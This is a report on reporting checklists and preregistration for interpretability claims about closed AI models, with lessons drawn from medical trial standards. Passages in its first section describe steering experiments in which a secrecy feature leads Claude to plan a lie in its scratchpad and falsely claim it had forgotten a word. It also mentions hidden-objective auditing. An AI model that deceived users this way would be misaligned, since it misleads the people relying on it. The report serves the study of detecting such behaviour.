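# Minimum disclosure checklists for interpretability claims about closed AI models

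## What outsiders can and cannot check in a closed-model interpretability paper

Interpretability research tries to explain how an AI model turns input text into output text. A large language model processes each input using weights, which are numbers fixed by training, and produces activations, which are intermediate numbers passed from layer to layer. Neither has an obvious meaning. Researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind build tools that translate activations into concepts people recognise, and they often publish findings about models whose weights and activations nobody outside the company can inspect.

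In this report, a closed model is one whose weights and internal activations are available only to its developer and anyone the developer gives access. *OPEN-1B* (2026), a paper on a publicly auditable training run, sorts current systems into three tiers: closed models such as GPT Sol, Claude Opus, Gemini and Grok; open-weight models such as Qwen, Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM, whose weights anyone can download; and open-source models, whose developers also publish the training process. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, knew of no closed model whose provider gives users its internal states. So an outsider with a paid account can query the model but cannot repeat any of the internal measurements in a paper about it.

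### The methods

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features. A feature is a direction or unit in the activations that researchers take to stand for one concept. If x is the list of activations at one point in a text, the autoencoder computes an approximation

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

where d_i is the direction of feature i, f_i(x) is how strongly that feature is active, and b is a constant. Training minimises the squared gap between x and its approximation, plus a penalty on the total activity of the features, so that only a few of them are active at once. The part of x that the sum fails to reproduce lies outside the explanation. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and found, among millions of features, one that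 is active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on photographs of it.

An attribution graph shows, for one prompt, which features influenced other features and the output. When asked "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", Claude Haiku appears to recall the state first and then its capital. *ADAG* (2026) describes this finding as particularly well understood. The graph is drawn from an approximation of the model. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), which discusses a similar graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku working on a medical diagnosis, puts that caveat in a footnote.

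Steering means changing a model's activations along a chosen direction to see how its behaviour changes. When Templeton and colleagues held the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its highest observed value, the model described itself as the bridge.

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations. For example, a researcher might record activations while a model processes true and false sentences, train a classifier to tell the two sets apart, and apply it to new sentences. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, warn that probes need carefully chosen data and that simple probes detect correlations rather than causes. If most of the false sentences contained the word "not", a "truth probe" might detect negation instead of truth.

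A text readout turns activations into words. It might turn the activations at the word "Dallas" into "a city in Texas" (an invented example). Readouts are easy to read, but a wrong one can be just as fluent as a right one.

### Following one claim to publication

Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into three steps: breaking the network into parts, describing what each part does, and testing the descriptions. A published claim about a closed model involves a few more decisions, and most of them produce a number that outsiders can't know unless the developer publishes it.

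*Scaling Monosemanticity* comes close to claiming "this feature represents deception". The abstract lists features representing deception among those that change the model's output when researchers manipulate them, and one of the paper's main examples is a feature labelled as secrecy or discreetness. The paper is open about a good deal, which makes it a fair test case.

The team begins by picking behaviours to look for. Templeton and colleagues present features for unsafe code, bias, sycophancy, deception and power-seeking, and dangerous content. Readers of any such paper see the behaviours that yielded something, but they can't check how many the team started with. That number matters because finding features for five out of five behaviours is a different result from finding them for five out of fifty.

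The paper gives a lot of detail about the next step, running the tool. The authors trained three autoencoders on the middle layer of the model, with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on any given token (a word or piece of a word), and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 65% of the features in the largest autoencoder were "dead", meaning they never became active across a sample of ten million tokens. The authors also mention a different penalty term they tried and abandoned.

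The next step, searching for relevant features, is much harder to see from outside. Nobody can read 34 million features, so the team wrote prompts about a concept and inspected the features that responded most strongly. When a single prompt turned up mostly punctuation and syntax features, they used sets of prompts and discarded features that also responded to unrelated "negative" prompts. Sometimes they had Claude write the prompts, such as examples of AIs pretending to be good. This is a sensible way to find features, but how strongly the chosen feature counts as evidence depends on how many prompts they wrote and how many candidates they passed over.

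The examples that illustrate a feature come from the 20 inputs that activate it most strongly, so they show the feature at its best. A larger random sample is available through a link. For four simpler features, including the Golden Gate Bridge feature, "Scaling Monosemanticity" used Claude 3 Opus to grade about a thousand activations each on a scale from 0 to 3. The strongest activations fitted the descriptions well and the weaker ones less so. The paper says that these four were chosen for their straightforward meanings and do not represent features in general. It had more difficulty measuring how reliably a feature responds to text that contains its concept. For a deception feature, a safety team would arguably most want to know the share of deceptive passages that fail to activate it, since a feature that misses most lies would be of little use as a detector.

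Labelling looks like the most innocent step, and I would not skip over it.

The excerpts printed for the secrecy feature mention black-ops work, a pseudonymous donation to a synagogue, and companies under secret court orders. None of these requires anyone to lie. "Confidentiality" would also have been a reasonable label, and a paper about a confidentiality feature would alarm fewer people. Only the developer knows how many labels people proposed and how often they disagreed.

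The team then held the secrecy feature at five times its maximum, and Claude used its scratchpad (a space for writing out reasoning before an answer) to plan a lie to the user. The team also told Claude to "forget" a word, which it cannot do, and Claude wrote that it had. When the team raised a feature for internal conflict to twice its maximum, Claude revealed the word and wrote that it could not forget it. Other demonstrations use three, ten and twenty times the maximum. Different features may well need different strengths, but a reader would like to know how many combinations of prompt and strength the team tried, and how many changed nothing or produced nonsense.

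Suppose, for illustration, that any strong push on the activations, in whatever direction, has a 2% chance of producing text that looks like lying. In 200 independent attempts (40 prompts at five strengths, say), the team should expect four such outputs, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%. The transcript in the paper would look the same whether the team made one attempt or 200. A control, such as the same push along a random direction, would expose the problem. Templeton and colleagues made a comparison of this general kind. They built simple probe directions from the same examples they had used to find the features, and in most cases those directions failed to steer the model as expected.

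Last, the team decides what to publish. Because Claude 3 Sonnet is proprietary, the authors withheld its size, left units off certain plots and used a simplified tokenizer. They also call their example of a chain of inferences from Kobe Bryant to Sacramento "somewhat cherry-picked", and add that for "some other prompts" the method exposed no interesting intermediate steps. That is honest, but they don't say how many prompts. Readers need a flow count, which gives the number of prompts, behaviours or features the team examined, excluded and finally reported.

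Caveats can also be weaker in a public announcement than in the paper itself. In the paper's abstract, the researchers say they lack rigorous methods for judging whether the features faithfully capture the model's computations. Anthropic's announcement for general readers called the features "likely to be a faithful part" of how the model represents the world. The two statements don't strictly contradict each other, but they leave quite different impressions.

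### What an outsider can rerun

Outsiders can still test a closed model's behaviour. If a paper reports that a model lies in response to a certain prompt, anyone with an account can try the prompt, and Michaelov and colleagues accept closed models for existence proofs of this sort. But the result may not hold later, because providers update and retire models. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test of recognising prime numbers on which the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 shifted by as much as 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. Hidden instructions and filters may also sit between the user and the model. Prompting cannot reveal whether a particular feature was active, and Anthropic states in its announcement that users of its models cannot manipulate features as its researchers did.

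Outsiders can check more when a model's weights are open. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses Gemma-2-2B, a small open-weight model, with a public dictionary of about 2.5 million features, and generates its graphs through the public interface of Neuronpedia, an interpretability platform. One of its prompts is the Dallas question, so a doubter can decide in advance what counts as a readable answer, run the same question for a city in every other state, and count the failures.

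A reader who doubts the Claude Haiku result has to take the developer's word for it. *ADAG* reports that separate researchers found very similar two-step circuitry in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open-weight model. That makes the Haiku result more believable, but it doesn't establish what share of Haiku's prompts gives a readable graph. That share depends on people as well as on the tool. *CRaFT* (2026) observes that earlier circuit tracing mostly analysed individual prompts or relied on manual inspection, often with human labels.

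Researchers can leave failed attempts out of a paper whether the model is open or closed, and releasing the weights doesn't reveal those attempts. But with open weights, readers can run their own attempts and count how many fail.

Michaelov and colleagues rate closed models as insufficient for mechanistic interpretability (the study of a model's internal mechanisms) and open-weight models as only sometimes sufficient, because some questions also require training data or training code. Their rating of closed models applies to researchers who lack access to the internals. A developer studying its own model has that access, so its results may be sound, but outside readers can't check whether they are.

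### Disclosure, access and quality

Complaints about closed-model papers often conflate disclosure, access and quality. Disclosure is what the authors include in the paper, access is what outsiders are allowed to test for themselves, and quality is whether the study was sound.

*Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) distinguishes several kinds of access to a model: sampling from it, fine-tuning it (training it further), inspecting its internals, modifying its internals, and obtaining background information such as training data. Interpretability often needs both inspection and modification, because probing requires reading activations and steering requires changing them. The core features the paper recommends for a research interface include output probabilities, fine-tuning and stable versions of models, but not activations, so a company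 could provide all of them and outsiders would still be unable to check the secrecy feature.

Being able to download a model such as Gemma doesn't guarantee that a study of it is good, either. Michaelov and colleagues point out that using an open model can't ensure that researchers chose relevant test data, measured what they meant to measure, or drew valid causal conclusions. But a careful study of Claude may be correct even if it reports almost none of its counts.

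The twelve-item checklist proposed in later sections is new, though assembled from named precedents, and its scores for papers from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are also new. A checklist addresses only disclosure. A paper that reports testing one prompt, at one strength, with no control, would earn full marks for reporting those facts, which would let readers see that its evidence is thin but would not make it stronger.

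A reported number, such as how many prompts a team tried, is less useful when outsiders can't verify it, and a checklist alone doesn't solve that. But reporting the number still commits named authors to a figure that a colleague or an auditor given access could later contradict. The number of prompts also reveals very little about how the company built its model, so a developer can report it without opening the weights to anyone.

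## What reporting checklists changed in medicine and biology

A doctor who reads a drug trial can't re-examine the patients, so if some dropped out, she knows only what the investigators chose to report. Medical researchers have spent about thirty years trying to fix this with reporting checklists, and others have measured whether the checklists made a difference. Some did, but others did almost nothing, and the failures are probably more useful than the successes to anyone drafting a checklist for AI papers.

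### CONSORT and how its items are chosen

The best-known checklist is CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials). It covers randomised trials, in which researchers assign patients to treatments by chance. It grew out of two 1994 initiatives, and an international group of trial researchers, statisticians and journal editors published the first version in 1996. Revisions followed in 2001 and 2010. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the current version, which has 30 items and a diagram.

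Most of the items are mundane. Authors have to state how they chose the number of patients, who knew which treatment each patient was getting, and what they changed after the trial began. They also have to cite the trial's entry in a public registry, which helps readers notice if the authors swapped one outcome for another.

To choose the items, the group searched the literature for criticisms of the 2010 list and drew up possible changes. It then ran a Delphi survey, in which participants rate proposals over several rounds. The first round had 317 participants and the third had 290. Statisticians and other methodologists were by far the largest group, and only 17 participants were patient representatives. Thirty invited experts discussed the results for two days in March 2023, using advisory polls and no fixed threshold for agreement, and the executive group settled the wording in April.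 The items were therefore chosen by expert judgement, informed by a literature review. The twelve-item checklist for AI papers was not based on a survey of this kind.

Like that checklist, CONSORT addresses only disclosure, and Hopewell and colleagues say explicitly that it is not an instrument for grading quality.

### What the flow diagram makes authors count

The CONSORT diagram follows patients through enrolment, assignment to a treatment, follow-up and analysis. For each group, authors must report how many people they assigned, how many received the intended treatment and how many they analysed for the main outcome. They must also report losses and exclusions after assignment, with reasons.

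In a hypothetical trial, researchers assess 260 people, find 40 ineligible, lose another 20 who decline, and assign the remaining 200 to a drug or a placebo.

| Stage | Drug | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned | 100 | 100 |
| Never started treatment | 4 | 1 |
| Stopped because of side effects | 22 | 0 |
| Lost contact | 4 | 4 |
| Analysed | 70 | 95 |
| Improved | 42 | 48 |

Among the patients analysed, 60% improved on the drug (42 of 70) and 51% on the placebo (48 of 95), so the drug looks better. If everyone who left the trial failed to improve, the rates are 42% and 48%, and the drug looks worse.

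Readers can also use the counts to work out the extremes. The drug group's improvement rate must lie between 42% (if none of the 30 missing patients improved) and 72% (if all of them did), and the placebo group's between 48% and 53%. The difference is therefore between 11 points against the drug and 24 points in its favour. A reader given only "60% versus 51%" could not tell that the trial left open which group did better.

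A paper that describes 70 prompts with readable attribution graphs, and leaves out 30 prompts without them, has the same hole in it.

### Journals that endorse CONSORT

Most of the evidence on CONSORT comes from comparing journals. Turner, Shamseer and colleagues (2012) reviewed 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials in *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting*. They used 27 measures: the 22 items of the 2001 checklist, four sub-items on blinding (keeping people unaware of who got which treatment) and a total score. Trials were reported more completely in journals that endorsed CONSORT than in other journals on 25 of the 27 measures.

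Only five of those differences were statistically significant at the reviewers' 1% level. The largest ratio was for allocation concealment, which means hiding the next assignment from the staff who enrol patients. The share of trials that described it adequately was 1.81 times as high in endorsing journals (99% confidence interval 1.25 to 2.61). The ratios were about 1.6 for explaining both the sample size and how the researchers generated the random sequence.

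Participant flow is not among the five, although 16 evaluations covering 2,140 trials looked at it. This slightly weakens the case for borrowing the flow diagram. *Assessment of reporting quality of randomized controlled trials* provides some evidence the other way, but only from trials of one type of dietary fibre. It found that the odds of a flow diagram were 13 times as high from 2010 onwards as before. However, the 95% interval runs from about 3 to 93, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of CONSORT from that of other changes in those years.

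The same worry applies to the whole review, because none of the 50 evaluations was a randomised experiment. A journal with careful editors may endorse CONSORT and also publish fuller reports, without the endorsement causing the fuller reports. A journal could also count as endorsing CONSORT if it only recommended the checklist in its instructions to authors. Three of the five reviewers disclosed that they had led CONSORT's development.

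Hopewell, Chan and colleagues wrote in the author manuscript of *CONSORT 2025 Statement* that it isn't clear whether the improvement in reporting goes beyond authors checking off more items. The version in the *BMJ* doesn't include that caveat.

In *Are CONSORT checklists submitted by authors adequately reflecting what information is actually*, Blanco, Biggane and colleagues (2018) compared completed checklists with the papers they describe. They picked 12 trials at random from three journals that publish the checklists. Six of the trials needed a specialised version of CONSORT, and none of those six teams had used it. For the other six, the researchers checked six core items, including participant flow and losses, and only one checklist matched its paper on all of them. One team claimed to have described how it concealed the assignments, but the paper said only that someone had picked a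 card blindly for each participant. Twelve trials is a small sample, but it is enough to show that a ticked box can be weak evidence that a paper reports the item.

### Asking for a checklist and enforcing one

Biologists have a similar list for experiments on live animals, called ARRIVE (Animal Research: Reporting of In Vivo Experiments), which dates from 2010. Hair, Macleod and colleagues (2019) tested this one experimentally in *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance*. They worked with the journal *PLOS ONE* to randomise manuscripts that arrived between March and June 2015. For half of them, the journal emailed the authors to ask for a completed ARRIVE checklist showing the page that addressed each item. It handled the other half as usual. Authors, editors and peer reviewers didn't know that a study was under way, and trained assessors scored the accepted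 papers without knowing which group each was in.

The checklist had almost no effect on reporting. No paper in either group complied with all 38 subitems, and the median paper complied with 37% of the relevant subitems in the control group and 40% in the checklist group. After correction for multiple tests, the only subitem that improved was details of how the animals lived, such as their food and light cycle, which 52% of papers reported in the control group and 74% in the checklist group. Reporting of excluded animals, the study's nearest equivalent to a flow count, was 13% in one group and 14% in the other. The correction was strict and may have hidden some smaller gains. In an exploratory comparison, 42% of papers in the checklist group stated whether the researchers had randomised the animals, against 29% in the control group. Manuscripts in the checklist group spent a median of nine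 days in the editorial office, compared with six in the control group.

Nobody at the journal compared the completed checklists with the manuscripts. If authors ignored two requests, their manuscript moved on anyway.

The *Nature* journals were stricter. From May 2013, they required researchers revising life-science manuscripts to complete a checklist stating whether they had taken certain precautions against bias and where the paper described them. In *Did a change in Nature journals' editorial policy for life sciences research*, Macleod and colleagues (2019) compared papers from before and after the change, and matched them with papers on similar topics in other journals. Their main measure was whether papers reported randomisation, blinding, sample size calculations and exclusions for animal experiments. In the *Nature* journals, the number reporting all four rose from 0 of 203 to 31 of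 189, or 16%. In the other journals, it went from 1 of 164 to 1 of 189.

The 16% figure reflects a strict measure, which counts only papers that satisfy all four items. If the items were independent, a journal would need about 95% compliance on each to reach 80% on all of them, since 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81. Compliance on individual items rose much further. After the change, 68% of papers in the *Nature* journals mentioned randomisation, compared with 12% elsewhere. Only 31% of the *Nature* papers reported exclusions, which held the total down.

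Much of the improvement came from authors admitting that they had not taken a precaution. The share of papers reporting a sample size calculation rose from 2% to 15%. Among the rest, the share that mentioned the subject, typically to disclose that no calculation was done, rose from under 2% to 58%. These disclosures help readers, even though the experiments themselves improved much less. "We ran no random-direction control" would be a similarly useful sentence in a paper about steering.

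Comparing the two studies does not cleanly isolate the effect of enforcement, because the *PLOS ONE* study was randomised and the *Nature* study was not. Authors also received the *Nature* checklist at revision, when they were close to publication and had every reason to cooperate, and authors who publish in *Nature* may differ from other authors. Not everything on the *Nature* checklist improved. Han, Olonisakin and colleagues (2017), in *A checklist is associated with increased quality of reporting preclinical biomedical research*, compared *Nature* with *Cell* and found no significant change in how often either journal's papers gave the sex of the animals. Still, the studies are consistent with the simple explanation that authors respond to a checklist when an editor is likely to enforce it.

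More recent attempts to get the benefits of checklists without an editor's involvement have had poor results. *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness* (2023) describes two randomised trials in which journals asked peer reviewers to check whether authors had reported particular items. The published papers were not substantially more complete. Reviewers are unpaid and busy, and authors can ignore their comments. Struthers, Harwood and colleagues (2025) tried to help authors earlier by building the guidance into writing templates, but found no reliable evidence that this worked (*There is no reliable evidence that providing authors with customized article templates*).

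Many medical journals still don't firmly enforce reporting guidelines. *EQUATOR reporting guideline use and editorial enforcement in four medical specialties* (2026) rates 20 high-impact journals on how firmly they apply them. Ten require authors to use a guideline. Six only refer to the general recommendations of an international editors' committee. The paper's table lists verification during peer review for only one journal, *JAMA Ophthalmology*.

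### MIAME and required data deposit

Microarrays are chips that measure the activity of thousands of genes at once. MIAME (Minimum Information About a Microarray Experiment), first published in 2001, lists what other scientists need to interpret such an experiment. It covers the raw measurements, the processed results, the samples, the design of the chip and the steps of the analysis. Many journals required authors to follow the list and also to deposit the data in a public database and print the accession number, which identifies the entry.

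An accession number is much harder to fake than a ticked box, because anyone can look it up and see whether the data are there, but authors don't always supply one. Macleod and colleagues checked papers with microarray data and found that 12 of 33 in the *Nature* journals gave an accession number before May 2013, and 21 of 38 did afterwards. In the comparison journals, the count went from 7 of 15 to 12 of 18. Neither change was statistically significant.

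MIAME's deposit requirement is the part that transfers least well to interpretability, because the developer of a closed model will not deposit its weights or activations. A team could still publish the full list of prompts it tried, with the outcome for each, so that readers could at least check the paper's totals.

### Length, counts and editors

The case for a short checklist rests mostly on common sense. Hair and colleagues recommend fewer items, and the *Nature* checklist had ten to ARRIVE's twenty, but neither study tested a short list against a long one. Vague items may do more harm than a large number of items. The assessors in the *PLOS ONE* study agreed almost perfectly on whether a paper's title named the species, but they agreed slightly less often than chance would predict on whether the authors had specified the unit of analysis for at least one test. If trained assessors can't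 tell whether a paper satisfies an item, the paper's authors probably can't either.

There is better evidence that a journal can get authors to report counts. After the *Nature* journals introduced their checklist, the share of animal studies giving exact sample sizes rose from 46% to 69%, while the share in comparison journals stayed at about 46% to 47%.

Unlike checklist ticks, counts also let readers catch mistakes without seeing the underlying data. Hair and colleagues began with 1,689 manuscripts. The journal rejected 192, authors withdrew 75, and the team excluded 153 because of errors, which left 1,269. Of those, the journal accepted 340 from the control group and 332 from the checklist group, for a total of 672. The abstract gives the total as 762, evidently because someone swapped two digits.

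Having a named enforcer seems to matter most, judging by the contrast between *PLOS ONE* and *Nature*, but it is also the hardest feature to copy. A journal editor can refuse to publish a paper until it includes the numbers. No outside editor has that power when an AI company publishes interpretability research on its own website.

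## Recording the plan before seeing the results

Preregistration means that a research team publicly posts a dated record of its hypotheses, design and planned analysis before the experiment starts. The team then follows the plan as closely as it can and lists any departures in its paper. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) gives roughly this definition and traces the practice to clinical trials. A team can preregister without an editor's permission.

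Recording the plan first is meant to stop researchers from choosing the outcome measure after seeing the results. Extra measures raise the odds of a lucky result just as extra steering attempts do. If a drug does nothing and researchers take twelve independent measures, each with a 5% chance of looking significant by luck, the chance that at least one does is about 46%. Measures taken on the same patients are usually correlated, which lowers the figure. If the paper reports only the lucky measure, the trial will look successful. This can happen without dishonesty, because people easily convince themselves that the measure that worked was the one they cared about all along. *On "Confirmatory" Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* (2025) describes a closely related practice called HARKing (hypothesising after the results are known) and warns that it makes false positives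 more likely whether or not anyone intends it.

Language models make the problem worse because running another attempt takes so little effort. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, simulated a study of anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull a person's estimate towards it. She ran 2,430 versions, varying the model, the system prompt, the treatment of outliers and other choices. Some versions showed strong human-like anchoring, some showed none, and some showed the reverse, and a researcher could have published any of these results. Vaccaro studied models' behaviour rather than their internals, but a steering experiment has just as many settings to adjust, plus the choice of feature, layer and strength.

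Drug researchers file their plans in public registries. The main American one, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000 and requires each entry to include the trial's primary outcome (its main measure of success) and secondary outcomes. Researchers in any field can use a general registry such as the Open Science Framework.

A registered report goes further than ordinary preregistration because a journal has reviewers assess the researchers' question and methods, then decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023) points out that this is harder to organise, because somebody has to find qualified reviewers for each proposal.

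### Evidence from medicine and psychology

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the same American institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published later. Investigators had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

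No analysis of these trials can show how much of this large drop was due to registration, because every trial after 2000 was registered and none before it was. Over the same period, the institute became more directly involved in running trials, and ordinary heart care improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to add anything. Trial reports also became more open in general, with a flow diagram like CONSORT's in 14 of the 25 later papers, compared with 5 of the 30 earlier ones. Kaplan and Irvin say that their design doesn't allow causal conclusions.

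Twelve of those 25 registered trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. Without a declared primary outcome, the investigators could have presented that measure as the main result, and the success rate might have looked much as it did before 2000. We can't tell whether the earlier investigators did this, because they left no dated plans to compare with their papers.

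*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel and colleagues, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested hypotheses. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports. Researchers weren't assigned to a format, though, and those with risky hypotheses have good reason to prefer a journal that commits to publishing before it sees the results. The format also both fixes the plan and stops the journal from rejecting dull results, so the 52-point gap can't be credited to the plan alone.

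Registering a plan doesn't guarantee that researchers follow it. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) compared all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015 with their earlier protocols or registry entries. The papers correctly reported 76% of the 97 declared primary outcomes and 55% of the declared secondary outcomes. They also reported 365 new outcomes without identifying them as new, an average of more than five per trial.

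The team sent the journals correction letters about 58 of the trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received, although all five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT.

*COMPare* has no unregistered trials to compare with, so it can't show whether registration reduces switching. The team also didn't judge whether researchers had good reasons for their changes. If researchers declared a change in their paper, the team counted the outcome as correctly reported. The team likewise disclosed two outcomes that it added after writing its own protocol.

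Goldacre and colleagues could count the switched outcomes without examining any patients, but only because the registry entries existed. Likewise, an outsider doesn't need the model's weights to compare a company's plan with its paper. This is a large part of the case for item 2 of the twelve-item checklist, which covers preregistration.

### Can anyone plan exploratory work?

Interpretability researchers can object that a team searching through 34 million features doesn't know what it will find, and that nobody would have thought to preregister a Golden Gate Bridge feature. If researchers had to specify every hypothesis in advance, they would miss the most interesting things in the model or write plans too vague to rule anything out.

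A team can explore a model freely without a plan and report what it found, such as "We looked around and found a feature that seems to respond to secrecy." But a claim like "Turning up this feature makes the model lie" predicts what will happen on prompts nobody has tried yet, so the team can test it like any other prediction. The team can say that its earlier work was exploratory, then pick one important claim and test it on fresh prompts under a dated plan.

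The prompts have to be new because the team chose the feature for its results on the old ones. Suppose a team tests 1,000 features on ten prompts each, none of the features affects lying, and the model produces something resembling a lie on 10% of prompts regardless. There is about an 80% chance that at least one feature will score five or more out of ten and look like a deception feature. On 200 new prompts, the same feature should produce about 20 apparent lies, the same number expected without any intervention.

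Vaccaro's preregistration template allows for an exploratory stage and includes questions about how many prompt versions the researchers went through and which models they tried. She notes that trying fifteen prompts before settling on one isn't necessarily misconduct, but readers should know about it. *Repetition Without Exclusivity* (2026), a study of small language models, began with a pilot, followed it with four preregistered hypotheses based on the pilot, and then added further exploratory analyses that were labeled separately.

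For their steering study, *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) also recorded their plan in advance. Open models sometimes write a minus sign where a plus belongs when they work through determinants and integrals. The team used 1,000 worked solutions to find the layers and the direction in the activations that seemed to produce the minus sign. They then recorded their predictions and numerical pass marks in git, which keeps dated versions of files, before scoring another 2,253 solutions.

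Subtracting the direction changed many of the wrong signs in four of the five models. For the fifth, Phi-4, the plan predicted that steering would change no more than 10% of cases, and it changed 6 of 145. A random direction of the same size changed one of 923 cases across all the models. In total, 23 of 29 predictions passed, and the paper lists the six that didn't.

One of the 23 passes on the scorecard is a steering test on Llama that the team added after freezing its plan and labelled exploratory, so the strict count is 22 of 28. According to the appendix, the plan for Gemma fixed layers 55 and 58, and the team scored those layers even though the new data pointed to layers 58 and 60, and recorded four near misses. The main text, however, describes layers 58 and 60 as the ones frozen in advance. This may be a writing error, but readers can spot the discrepancy because the paper sets out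 the terms of the plan next to the results.

The work on Gemma also shows a drawback of planning, though it seems a minor one. A team can commit itself to a test that turns out not to be the best. Agarwal and colleagues dealt with this by scoring the plan as written and reporting the stronger effects at the better layers separately.

A plan can also end a project early. In *Before the Choice* (2026), a study of what language models represent before they make a choice, the plan required a probe to beat four baselines. The probe beat one by two percentage points and fell 17 points short of another, which was demanding because it also used the model's actual choice. The team reported that its main hypothesis had failed and did not run the follow-up tests that depended on it. Without a plan, the team could easily have written the paper around the one baseline the probe beat.

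### A five-line plan for a steering claim

A useful plan can be very short. This invented example tests whether a feature, F, makes a model lie:

1. Claim: raising F to five times its highest observed activation makes model M (exact version) lie to users more often than an equally large push in a random direction.
2. Test: 200 prompts, written after the date of this plan by someone who has not seen F's examples. Each prompt runs once with F, once with a new random direction and once with no change.
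3. Outcome: the share of answers that contain a lie under the attached definition. Two graders decide, without knowing which run they are reading. Nonsense answers stay in the total and count as no lie.
4. Pass mark: the share with F is at least 20 percentage points higher than the share with random directions.
5. Reporting: we will publish all three shares whatever they are, with a dated reason for any change to this plan, and the number of features, prompts and strengths we tried before writing it.

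If F produces 70 lies and the random directions produce 4, the shares are 35% and 2%, and the claim passes. If F produces 30 instead, the gap is 13 points and the claim fails, even though F clearly has an effect. The paper should then report both the failure and the size of the effect, as *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) does for trends that miss a preregistered threshold.

Passing wouldn't settle what F represents. Agarwal and colleagues also applied their steering to correct answers, and in Llama it broke 131 of the 138 correct minus signs on determinants, which showed that the direction represented "minus" rather than "mistake". To call F a deception feature rather than a secrecy feature, a team needs a sixth line with prompts on which the model can keep a secret without lying.

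Teams also have to decide what happens when they depart from the plan. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026), a language-model study, had a rule that any recorded deviation would make every claim "descriptive only", and then had to apply it. This is admirably strict, but it gives researchers a reason not to record small deviations. *COMPare* accepts changes if the authors declare them, which is probably better for a field that is new to recording plans in advance.

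### Dating a plan when the model is closed

A drug trial takes years, so investigators can't easily run it in secret and then register it. A developer can run a steering experiment in an afternoon, look at the results, and then file the plan. If the model is closed, no outsider could tell. The second line of the sample plan is meant to help prevent this, because the results can't exist before the prompts do. It would help more if someone outside the company wrote the prompts.

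The date itself can also be weak evidence. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026) clearly states that its "pre-registered" predictions were timestamped and hashed files in the project's own repository, not entries in an independent registry. (A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if anyone edits the file.) When only the researchers hold the record, readers have to trust them. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, a study of automated feature labels, lists the decision rules, the outcomes and which analyses were not preregistered, but the preprint promises to release the preregistration file only later, with the code.

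A company that doesn't want competitors to read its plan could publish only a cryptographic hash of it on the day it writes the plan, then release the plan with the paper so that anyone could check that it matches the hash. A team could still post hashes for ten plans and reveal only the one that worked. Posting every hash in one public list would at least let readers count the plans that never turned into papers.

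Researchers can also fix the answer in advance instead of the analysis, by deliberately giving a model a hidden property and asking auditors who don't know what it is to find it. The auditors can't redefine success afterwards, because somebody already knows the right answer. "Auditing language models for hidden objectives" (Anthropic, March 2025) reports a blind auditing exercise of this type. Such tests suit claims about a method ("our tools can uncover a hidden objective") better than claims about a particular feature in a commercial model, where nobody knows the right answer. A planted objective may also be easier to find than one that arose by accident in training.

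## Model cards, conference checklists and the STREAM standard

Machine-learning researchers have written their own reporting standards, all of which have had to deal with companies that keep code, data or models private. The older standards mostly let a company decline to answer. STREAM, a 2025 standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities, comes closer to what interpretability papers need because it gives developers a way to account for details they can't publish.

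### Model cards

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell et al., 2019) proposed the model card, a short document that a developer publishes alongside a trained model. Its nine headings cover the model's details, intended uses, groups and conditions that might affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, results, ethical considerations and caveats.

The most useful part of a model card is probably the breakdown of results by group. Suppose a classifier detects smiles correctly in 95% of all photographs but only 80% of those of older men (an invented example). A model card would show this gap, which the overall figure hides.

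Mitchell and colleagues expected some developers to keep their training data secret, and those developers can give basic facts about it instead, such as how many examples come from each group. Nobody has to publish code or weights. But a model card covers what a model does and how well it does it. None of its nine headings is about the model's internals, so a developer could fill in all of them without helping readers judge a claim about a deception feature.

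*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) calls model cards the most widely adopted effort of this kind. AI companies now use the names "model card" and "system card" for much longer reports that include safety tests, and the paper found little consistency in how much those reports reveal about the tests.

### What NeurIPS requires

Most machine-learning researchers will have filled in the checklist for NeurIPS, a large annual conference in the field. NeurIPS (2021) based it partly on model cards and on an earlier reproducibility checklist, and copied some of the wording. Authors answer yes, no or NA to each of the 16 questions in the current version, and can add a sentence or two of justification. The answers appear with the published paper.

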